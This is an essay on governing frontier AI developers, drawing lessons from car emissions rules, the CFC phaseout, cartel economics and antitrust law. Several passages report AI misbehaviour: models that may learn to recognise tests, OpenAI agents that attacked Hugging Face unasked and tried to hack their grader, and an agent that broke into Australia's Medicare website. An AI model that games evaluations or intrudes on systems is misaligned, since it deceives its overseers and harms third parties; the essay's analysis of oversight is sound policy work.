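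In May 1972, William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, refused to suspend the limits. The following February, a federal appeals court made him reconsider, on the grounds that wrongly refusing a delay would do more damage than wrongly granting one. The court was understandably worried about jobs and the economy, but a company that wasn't ready to meet the limits could benefit from that worry. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) reports concerns at the time that Chrysler was stalling, because it spent only 10% to 16% as much on emissions research as General Motors and Ford.

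General Motors and Ford were further ahead than Chrysler with catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Both told the EPA they could introduce converters on some 1975 cars, and both proposed emission limits for California that they said would require converters. They may have been trying to raise Chrysler's costs, but a gradual start also suited them for practical reasons.

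In April 1973, Ruckelshaus granted the suspension and set temporary limits. He made them stricter in California, which accounted for about a tenth of national car sales, so that every manufacturer would have to gain experience with converters.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 national limit | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
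| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1, then 0.4 in 1976 |
| Actual 1975 limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Actual 1975 limit, elsewhere | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1981 national limit | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Almost all carmakers adopted catalytic converters in 1975, although Time had reported Ruckelshaus's estimate that only 10% of that year's cars sold outside California would need them. Congress postponed the full limits again in 1977. The carbon monoxide limit took effect in 1981, six years late, but the EPA gave waivers to about a third of petrol models for that year and the next.

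The ratchet effect therefore explains much of the delay, but the law still worked. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, studied patents from 1970 to 1998 and concluded that the standards led to more innovation and made American carmakers more innovative relative to foreign ones. Controls on a 1981 car cost roughly $875 to $1,350 in 2002 dollars. Regulators had generally underestimated the cost, and manufacturers had overestimated it by a wider margin. Cars on the road are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), although many later rules contributed.

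The same companies faced a federal airbag mandate in 1969, with different results. Gerard and Lave (2007) argue in *Experiments in technology forcing* that how an agency implements a mandate greatly affects its results. From 1972 to 1975, the EPA held hearings and assessed the technology itself, so it didn't have to take the manufacturers' word for what was possible. Catalyst suppliers gave evidence, some of it under subpoena. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, were also planning to sell cars with new engines that could meet the limits without a converter. An AI regulator would need similar sources of information, such as cloud companies, independent researchers and smaller developers.

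### DuPont and the ozone layer

CFCs, the chemicals that refrigerator makers had to give up in the 1990s, also went into foams and spray cans. To protect the ozone layer, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to a complete phaseout by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

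A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont making about a quarter, but smaller manufacturers had entered the market and were driving prices down. DuPont invested more than $400 million in substitutes, and the British company ICI also invested heavily, while the smaller producers were far behind. DuPont supported international limits and in March 1993 announced it would speed up its own phaseout by a year. Puller cites analysts who thought DuPont wanted a market with few competitors in place of a crowded one. The head of the United Nations Environment Programme said the hard part of the negotiations was deciding which companies would gain an advantage.

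Commercial advantage can't explain all of DuPont's behavior. The company resisted a complete phaseout until March 1988, when a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning. But DuPont would probably have been less helpful if its rivals had owned the substitutes. Its self-interest did the public little harm here, since the world needed the rule it supported.

AI safety methods are harder to keep exclusive than new refrigerants, as the spread of training from human feedback showed. Easy copying is good for safety once a method exists, but judging by Puller's model, it weakens the incentive to develop one in the hope of prompting a stricter rule. If every developer could copy a new safeguard at once, its inventor would gain no advantage from a law that required it. Puller suggests funding public-interest research when firms have a strong reason to suppress innovation,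 which seems sensible for AI too.

### Cheating on the test

A firm that can't meet a standard can also fake compliance. In September 2015, the EPA accused the Volkswagen Group of selling about 480,000 diesel cars with software that ran the emissions controls during official tests and switched them off in normal driving. Johnson traces the computer-controlled engine partly to the emissions rules of the 1970s, so technology that helped carmakers comply with those rules later made cheating easier.

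Guo, Parlane and Ryan (2025), in *Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry*, model two carmakers that first invest in cleaner technology, then learn whether it works and decide whether to cheat. A firm that gets away with cheating avoids the cost of complying, and one that is caught pays a penalty and has to comply anyway. In the simplest version, a firm cheats if:

chance of detection × penalty < chance of escaping detection × cost of complying

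If complying would cost $1 billion and the regulator catches 20% of cheats, any penalty below $4 billion is too small to deter cheating. If it catches only 5%, the penalty has to reach $19 billion. Successful research makes complying cheaper, which makes cheating less tempting. But firms that expect to cheat also do less research, so a weak test can slow the innovation that a standard is supposed to force.

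In the model, raising penalties usually leads to more research, but within a middle range it leads to less. In that range, stricter enforcement makes both firms less likely to cheat after failed research, which raises their profits and so makes failure less costly. The model also suggests that firms won't voluntarily give up the option of cheating, even when they would all earn more if everyone gave it up.

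Regulators missed the Volkswagen software, and researchers found it by accident. The group that commissioned their study had hoped to show that modern diesels were clean. Their discovery is a good reason to check products outside the official test, especially with AI, because a model might learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do so. The developer could then report excellent results in good faith. Regulators therefore need to see how models behave in ordinary use and how developers produced the results they report.

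### Regulating developers instead of models

An AI rule first has to define whom it covers. SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such thresholds become outdated. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which did better at mathematics and programming by taking longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at those subjects but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

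Computing power is also awkward to count. States could disagree about whether to include the work wasted when a training run fails and restarts, or the computing that one model uses to write training material for another. Companies could choose methods that kept them just under the limit. Basing the rule on dangerous abilities instead might be worse, because a developer could avoid the rule by not looking for those abilities.

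Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI developers rather than individual models. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. A regulator could examine what tests of a finished model would not reveal, such as whether an employee could sabotage security systems, or how the company uses a powerful model internally. They compare this with banking, where a failure in a company's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Medicines don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

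A developer might split its spending among several companies to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest developers would not be enough in that case, but argue that it would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would carry risks of their own.

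The laws that legislators have actually passed mostly combine features of the model and the company.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over 10²⁶ operations for a model and $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as California | Over 10²⁵ operations for a model, whatever the revenue |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, protect them from theft, report serious incidents |
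| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under California's revenue threshold, a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing would avoid the most extensive duties. A threshold based on research spending would include it.

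Neither state law is technology-forcing. Each developer writes its own safety framework and must follow it, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. The fines are also small. If regulators caught half of all violations, a developer that cared only about the fine would break California's rule whenever complying cost more than $1 million. Anthropic spends that much on computing about every 15 minutes. Bad publicity probably matters more to these companies than the fines. The largest European fine would be much harder to ignore, at $1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion.

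### Government access before release

The US executive branch has moved faster than Congress. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

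Officials can negotiate over individual models like this only because there are so few developers. They also have good reason to examine a model before its public release, because a developer can't recall weights once someone has stolen or published them. The EPA similarly certified prototypes before manufacturers could sell the cars.

However, the EPA published its limits in grams per mile years ahead, while a developer that wants to satisfy the White House has no comparable target for its research. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks, and cite two legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Puller's finding that a flexible regulator can do nearly as well as a committed one is little reassurance here,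 because it depends on firms being able to predict how the regulator will respond to better technology. If they can't, lobbying may be a better investment than safety research.

### Auditors inside the companies

Someone has to check that developers follow any rule that is set. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims, much as accountants check a company's books. The auditors would examine how a developer trains its models, its security and its internal decisions, and would interview its staff. They would then publish their conclusions without revealing trade secrets.

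Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI in general. They suggest the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and consider the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer. Nobody can yet reach the third or fourth level, so even a good audit today leaves room for a developer to mislead its auditor.

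Audits also go out of date, because a developer can change a model or the software around it days after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine regular deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after major releases or incidents.

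Two developers moved some way toward this in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a set scope of work. All four can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

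These terms are better than an invitation to test a finished product, because someone working inside the company can notice things nobody thought to disclose. They are still weaker than bank supervision, which a bank can't refuse.

Auditors are already tempted to be lenient with developers that hire them, and having few developers strengthens the temptation. An AI auditor with two clients could lose half its work if one left, a far larger share than an accounting firm with hundreds of clients would lose. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and a body that audits the auditors. Several of them work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as relevant experience.

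Auditing is also becoming less voluntary. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will begin designating organizations that can verify AI risks. Developers promised outside audits under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026.

### Capture, newcomers and foreign developers

Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a particular danger when a few companies hold most of the expertise. Unocal, an oil company, showed California's air regulator in 1991 that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply. The regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with a patent application Unocal hadn't mentioned. Unocal announced its patent in 1995, and courts let it collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. An AI regulator could avoid this specific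 problem by making developers disclose their patents before it adopts their methods.

Some executives want the industry to do part of the regulating. In 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI version of FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Puller's model would predict support from companies that expect to comply more easily than their rivals. Executives may also support regulation because the technology frightens them, and we can't tell from their public statements which motive matters more.

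Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces federal law under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI body without such supervision would be much easier for its members to control. The best protection is probably for the government to employ people who can judge the evidence themselves, as the EPA did. Rivals can also help expose one another's excuses, provided they haven't agreed to stay quiet.

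Another worry is that large companies can afford paperwork that would put a new one out of business. A high spending threshold largely avoids this, since a start-up with $20 million would never reach it. For cars, Congress instead let small manufacturers such as American Motors sell models in 1981 and 1982 that emitted twice as much nitrogen oxide as larger companies' cars could. This did limited harm because American Motors sold relatively few cars. The same leniency would be much riskier for a small AI developer whose model could cause a catastrophe, so it would be better to help that developer by paying for its tests.

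Foreign developers are the hardest to reach with standards. American exhaust limits applied to every new car sold in the country, including imports, and the Swedish carmaker Volvo was the first company to ask for a delay. Europe's AI Act likewise applies to foreign companies that offer their models there. But a Chinese developer can publish an open-weight model that people in Europe and America can download, without selling anything in either place. The Montreal Protocol's members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, but similar restrictions would not stop downloads, which don't pass through customs.

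A strict national rule might also shift development to places without one. This is a reason to be careful about costly rules, but it isn't a strong argument against inspecting the American companies that lead the field, since some of the most serious risks would first appear in their newest models. For abilities that have already spread, Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that restrictions would work without close cooperation between governments. They recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would help no matter who built the attacker's model.

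## Safety agreements among competing developers

Firms in a small industry can also agree on limits among themselves, without waiting for a government standard. The millions of households that buy clean technology could not do this, but the largest American AI developers are few enough to meet in person. Executives from the top five did so at the White House on September 29, 2026.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the size of a group affects whether its members will pay for something that benefits them all. Suppose a test for dangerous abilities costs $100 million to develop and would save the industry $1 billion in accidents. If five developers share that benefit equally, each gains $200 million, so any one of them would pay for the test even if the others paid nothing. If fifty developers share it, each gains only $20 million, and they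 would have to bargain over the cost. Among a million firms, each would gain $1,000, and nobody would notice whether a particular firm had paid. Olson concluded that large groups need either compulsion or a separate reward for members who contribute. Carbon prices and solar rebates are fairly good examples of such measures.

Olson didn't think small groups would do enough. The developer that pays for a test counts only its own $200 million benefit, so it would turn down a better test that cost $300 million. It also leaves out harm to people outside the group. Each developer may wait for another to pay, and Olson expected the largest member to bear more than its share of the cost.

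Slowing down is harder to arrange than paying for a test, which a developer can usefully do alone. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so it needs them to slow down too, and it needs some reason to trust that they will continue.

### When restraint among rivals lasts

Economists have mostly studied this kind of trust in cartels that fix prices. In the textbook case, five identical firms sell the same product and agree on a high price, which earns each of them a profit of $20 million a year, or $100 million in total. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all the customers and nearly the whole $100 million. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, so no firm makes a profit after that.

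Let M be the group's yearly profit, *n* the number of firms, and δ the value a firm puts on next year's profit compared with this year's. A firm keeps to the agreement if its share of the profit forever is worth at least as much as taking everything once:

(M / n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Restraint can last among five firms only if each values next year's profit at 0.8 or more of this year's. At exactly 0.8, $20 million a year forever is worth $100 million today, which is what a firm would get by cheating. The threshold is only 0.5 for two firms, but it would be 0.999999 for a million. Meeting the threshold makes lasting restraint possible, but the same firms could also compete hard every year, so somebody still has to persuade them to start cooperating.

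Secrecy makes restraint harder. Firms notice a price cut quickly because their customers leave, but a developer can train a stronger model for months without telling anyone. If the others take T periods to find out, the cheater collects its gains for all T periods, and the threshold rises to (1 − 1/n)^(1/T).

| Number of firms | Threshold if rivals notice after one period | Threshold if rivals notice after four periods |
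|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

Two firms that take four periods to notice cheating find it about as hard to keep an agreement as six firms that notice it after one.

If one developer can win the race outright, the others can't punish it afterwards for breaking a safety agreement. Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion and each of five developers has a 20% chance of winning it at the agreed pace. A developer that raises its chance to 50% by breaking the agreement gains $300 billion on average. If everyone knew which year would be the last, nobody would hold back in that year. Developers would then have no credible way to punish a breach in the year before, so nobody would hold back in that year either, and so on back to the first year.

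An uncertain end date damages cooperation less than a known one. Suppose each firm values next year's profit at 0.95 of this year's, and there is a 10% chance each year that the contest ends. The effective value of next year's profit is then 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, and five firms can still cooperate. If the chance is 20%, the value falls to 0.76, and two firms could still cooperate but five could not. The prospect of winning a trillion dollars when the contest ends makes cooperation harder still, and this calculation leaves it out.

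Safety agreements have one advantage over cartels. A firm that undercuts a cartel's agreed price loses nothing unless its rivals retaliate, but a developer that breaks a safety agreement by rushing may cause a disaster that also hurts itself. If its managers believe this, they have some reason to keep the agreement even when nobody would detect a breach.

### What developers have promised so far

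In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including promises to test their models before release and protect the weights from theft. Nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting weights was 17%, although a company that guards its weights well may have good reasons not to describe how.

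At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. A framework states what level of risk the developer would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Many published frameworks, and in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards against biological weapons.

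Developers later weakened some of the promises that could have made them fall behind their rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the change. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. Time reported that Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026 and replaced it with a promise to delay only if it led the race and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

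Developers' promises to publish documents have therefore lasted better than promises that could put them behind their competitors. Changing the latter was arguably rational, since a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the changes suggest that a promise to slow down needs to bind several companies at once.

### Promises that carry a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds binding promises to the earlier model of two racing teams. In the earlier model, punishing careless teams can backfire when the risk is low. A team that skips precautions still moves faster, but it may lose everything if it has a setback.

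In the new version, the teams can first agree to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A team that accepts and then cuts corners loses some of its speed, either because its partner punishes it, at some cost to the partner's own speed, or because an outside institution does. A team that openly refuses faces no penalty. Teams tend to copy whichever strategies do well, and the strategies include:

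- promising to be safe, keeping the promise and punishing a partner that breaks it;
- promising and keeping the promise, but leaving the punishing to others;
- promising and then cheating;
- refusing to promise and taking risks openly;
- refusing to promise but always being safe anyway.

Teams that use either of the first two strategies take risks themselves when a rival refuses to promise, so a reckless team can't exploit their caution by refusing. If it promises and then cheats, it is punished. Han and colleagues found that such agreements produced safer behavior than punishment alone where competition leads to too much risk. Where the risk was low enough to be worth taking, teams stayed free to take it. The agreements worked with either kind of punishment.

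The result is encouraging, but two of the model's assumptions fit frontier AI badly. In the model, a setback hurts only the team that took the risk, so a team that refuses harms no one else. If the setback were a catastrophe, that team would be the main danger, and the others would add to the danger by becoming careless in response. The model also assumes that someone can slow down a team that cheats. Anthropic has no obvious way to slow down OpenAI, although a government or a cloud company that controlled the supply of computing power might be able to.

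### Amodei's call to slow down together

By July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted independent tests before release and a single US-led body to set standards (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

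In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers should slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. His second was an incident at OpenAI in which a large group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

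The essay proposes three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its own employees, so that others can check what it does.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

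Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei writes that slowing down means taking enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm it, not halting training. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

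These steps match what the repeated game requires. Outside evaluators shorten the time a developer can cheat unnoticed, which is why Amodei calls them the key to verifying any agreement. The third step deals with developers outside the agreement, which could otherwise catch up while its members held back. The essay is less clear about what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement.

Other executives responded quickly. Sam Altman backed the call and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, Constantin (2026) reported on September 12 in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Elon Musk also responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Within days, Altman added that OpenAI wouldn't wait for legislation, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind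 for several weeks.

Karpf doubts that the plan is as neutral as it looks. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI when Amodei published it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's pace would tend to protect the company in front. Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere but thinks they come second to his commercial ambitions, since he isn't worried enough to delay the share sale. This suspicion is reasonable, and DuPont's support for limits on CFCs deserved it too. A rule can be good even if its sponsor profits from it, but the sponsor's stake makes it more important that someone else writes the details.

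### The White House Accord

President Trump initially opposed a slowdown. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that he threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against companies that tried to slow AI development, but later invited their leaders to lunch.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, is two pages long. Trump signed it on September 29 with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that the others use. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

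1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The company also ensures that its models don't break into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
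4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord creates no legal requirements, although its text states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so the Accord omits Amodei's main request. Each company promises to supervise itself, and no company's duties depend on what the others do, so the Accord is hardly a bargain between rivals. Auditors could help reveal cheating, but they would report to the board of the company they audit. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. The other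 companies have no right to see the reports either, so an agreement on pace would be difficult to build on these audits without changing who reads them.

The administration's AI task force has since made the promises more specific by agreeing with company leaders, on December 3, on deadlines for four of the Accord's central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The six companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by December 31, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot, so a company that misses one will have to explain why, even if nobody can fine it.

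OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a body of their own, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Görgen writes that their representatives have been meeting since July and hope to launch it by early 2027. It isn't yet clear how SAFA would relate to the Accord.

| | Amodei's proposal | White House Accord | Planned SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers in democratic countries, with other countries later | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
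| Main purpose | Common standards and limits on pace | Controls and audits inside each company | Shared testing before release and incident reporting |
| Who checks | Outside evaluators working inside each company | Outside auditors who report to each company's board | The body itself, which the companies would fund |
| Government's role | Support for steps that are legally difficult | Signed the Accord and agreed on deadlines | No overseer so far |

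### What antitrust law allows

Rivals can keep a safety agreement more easily when they are few, watch each other closely and can punish any that cheat, but the same conditions help them keep a price-fixing agreement. Competition authorities therefore have good reason to worry when such firms start meeting regularly, whatever is on the agenda. The carmakers that shared their pollution-control patents allegedly used that cooperation to hold the technology back.

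The main American law on agreements between competitors is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids those that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the consumers want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

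The complaint relies on press reports and executives' announcements, not leaked emails or secret meetings, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs treat this as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for an exemption as proof of intent. To win, they will need to show an actual agreement to slow down. Companies can legally decide, each on its own, to be careful after reading the same essay, and OpenAI's work with its rivals may have been about testing or incident reports. But even a weak lawsuit could make company lawyers wary of future meetings between the developers.

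Supporters of an exemption want to remove that fear. AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This exemption would be much broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay, and the term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from new competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. A company could consistently ask for both, since it might want a law and also want to coordinate until Congress passes one. But Ferguson's doubts matter because the FTC helps enforce antitrust law.

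Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose supervised safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. A supervising official could let developers compare dangerous incidents and agree on tests, but stop them if they began discussing prices, customers or launch dates. Launch dates would be hard to exclude, because an agreement on pace is largely an agreement about when to release models.

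Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption for competing developers who agree that safety requires a slowdown, but would welcome guidance from the authorities. The experts are unnamed and come from across the political spectrum. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that restricted competition. Another thought developers had already shown that they don't respond to the right incentives, and preferred government rules set in advance.

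Many of these experts would rely on the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. One doubted this would work, because courts normally count only benefits to competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. A shared safety test could pass the rule of reason fairly easily, since it helps customers compare products. An agreement to delay better models looks much more like the engineers' ban.

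Guidance could come as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. The electric utilities behind the refrigerator prize asked the department about their plan in 1992. A letter is quick and easy to withdraw if the companies abuse it, but it doesn't stop customers from suing, as the four consumers did. Only Congress could prevent such lawsuits. The experts object to involving Congress because a statute might become outdated or serve short-term political aims. A letter is probably enough for testing and sharing incidents. Developers would take a large legal risk if they agreed to a real slowdown without a statute, and it seems right that a slowdown should require one.

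At present the companies have neither. Austin thinks the Accord's approval of regular meetings looks like a soft antitrust waiver that the administration can withdraw whenever it dislikes what the companies decide. Ferguson attended the signing and revealed the next morning that the FTC had been investigating several signatories for weeks. Trump later appointed him to the AI task force. The companies therefore have reason to cooperate on whatever the administration favors and to avoid anything it might call a slowdown.

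### Whether executives should decide this

Even a lawful agreement would leave a few executives making decisions for everyone else. Austin objects that nobody elected them, that they meet in private and that both they and the officials who oversee them gain from moving fast. More broadly, the journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that no one voted to build machines that could replace people, and that people wouldn't vote for it if given the chance.

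Lovely was commenting on a November social media post in which Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI. Amodei wrote that the need for AI "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes" is a constant theme of his essays. In his September essay, he also argues that a slower pace would give society more time to debate how to use AI. Developers already decide how fast to move without asking anyone. Refusing to let them coordinate would leave the same few people deciding separately, under more pressure to hurry, and wouldn't give the decision to voters.

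Polls suggest that many Americans would welcome the result. Austin cites surveys in which 57% favored immediate federal regulation and 63% favored a pause in AI development and data center construction until safeguards were in place. In another, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Poll answers don't always translate into votes, and people often support a pause more readily than they accept its drawbacks. The elected president wanted the companies to press ahead. An executive who slows down could claim, with some truth, to be following public opinion or defying the government.

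The lack of a mandate matters more for some agreements than for others. Sharing reports of dangerous incidents takes very little away from anyone. Waiting six months delays whatever medical or economic benefits the next models would have brought, but Congress can end the delay by law. Companies that write permanent standards for newcomers are doing a legislature's job, and their self-interest could shape the result for years. Austin asks that any system be at least representative, transparent and accountable. Developers could meet part of that demand now by publishing the terms of any limit on the pace of development and giving a public body the power to cancel it.

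An American public body would still give people outside the United States no say. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox.
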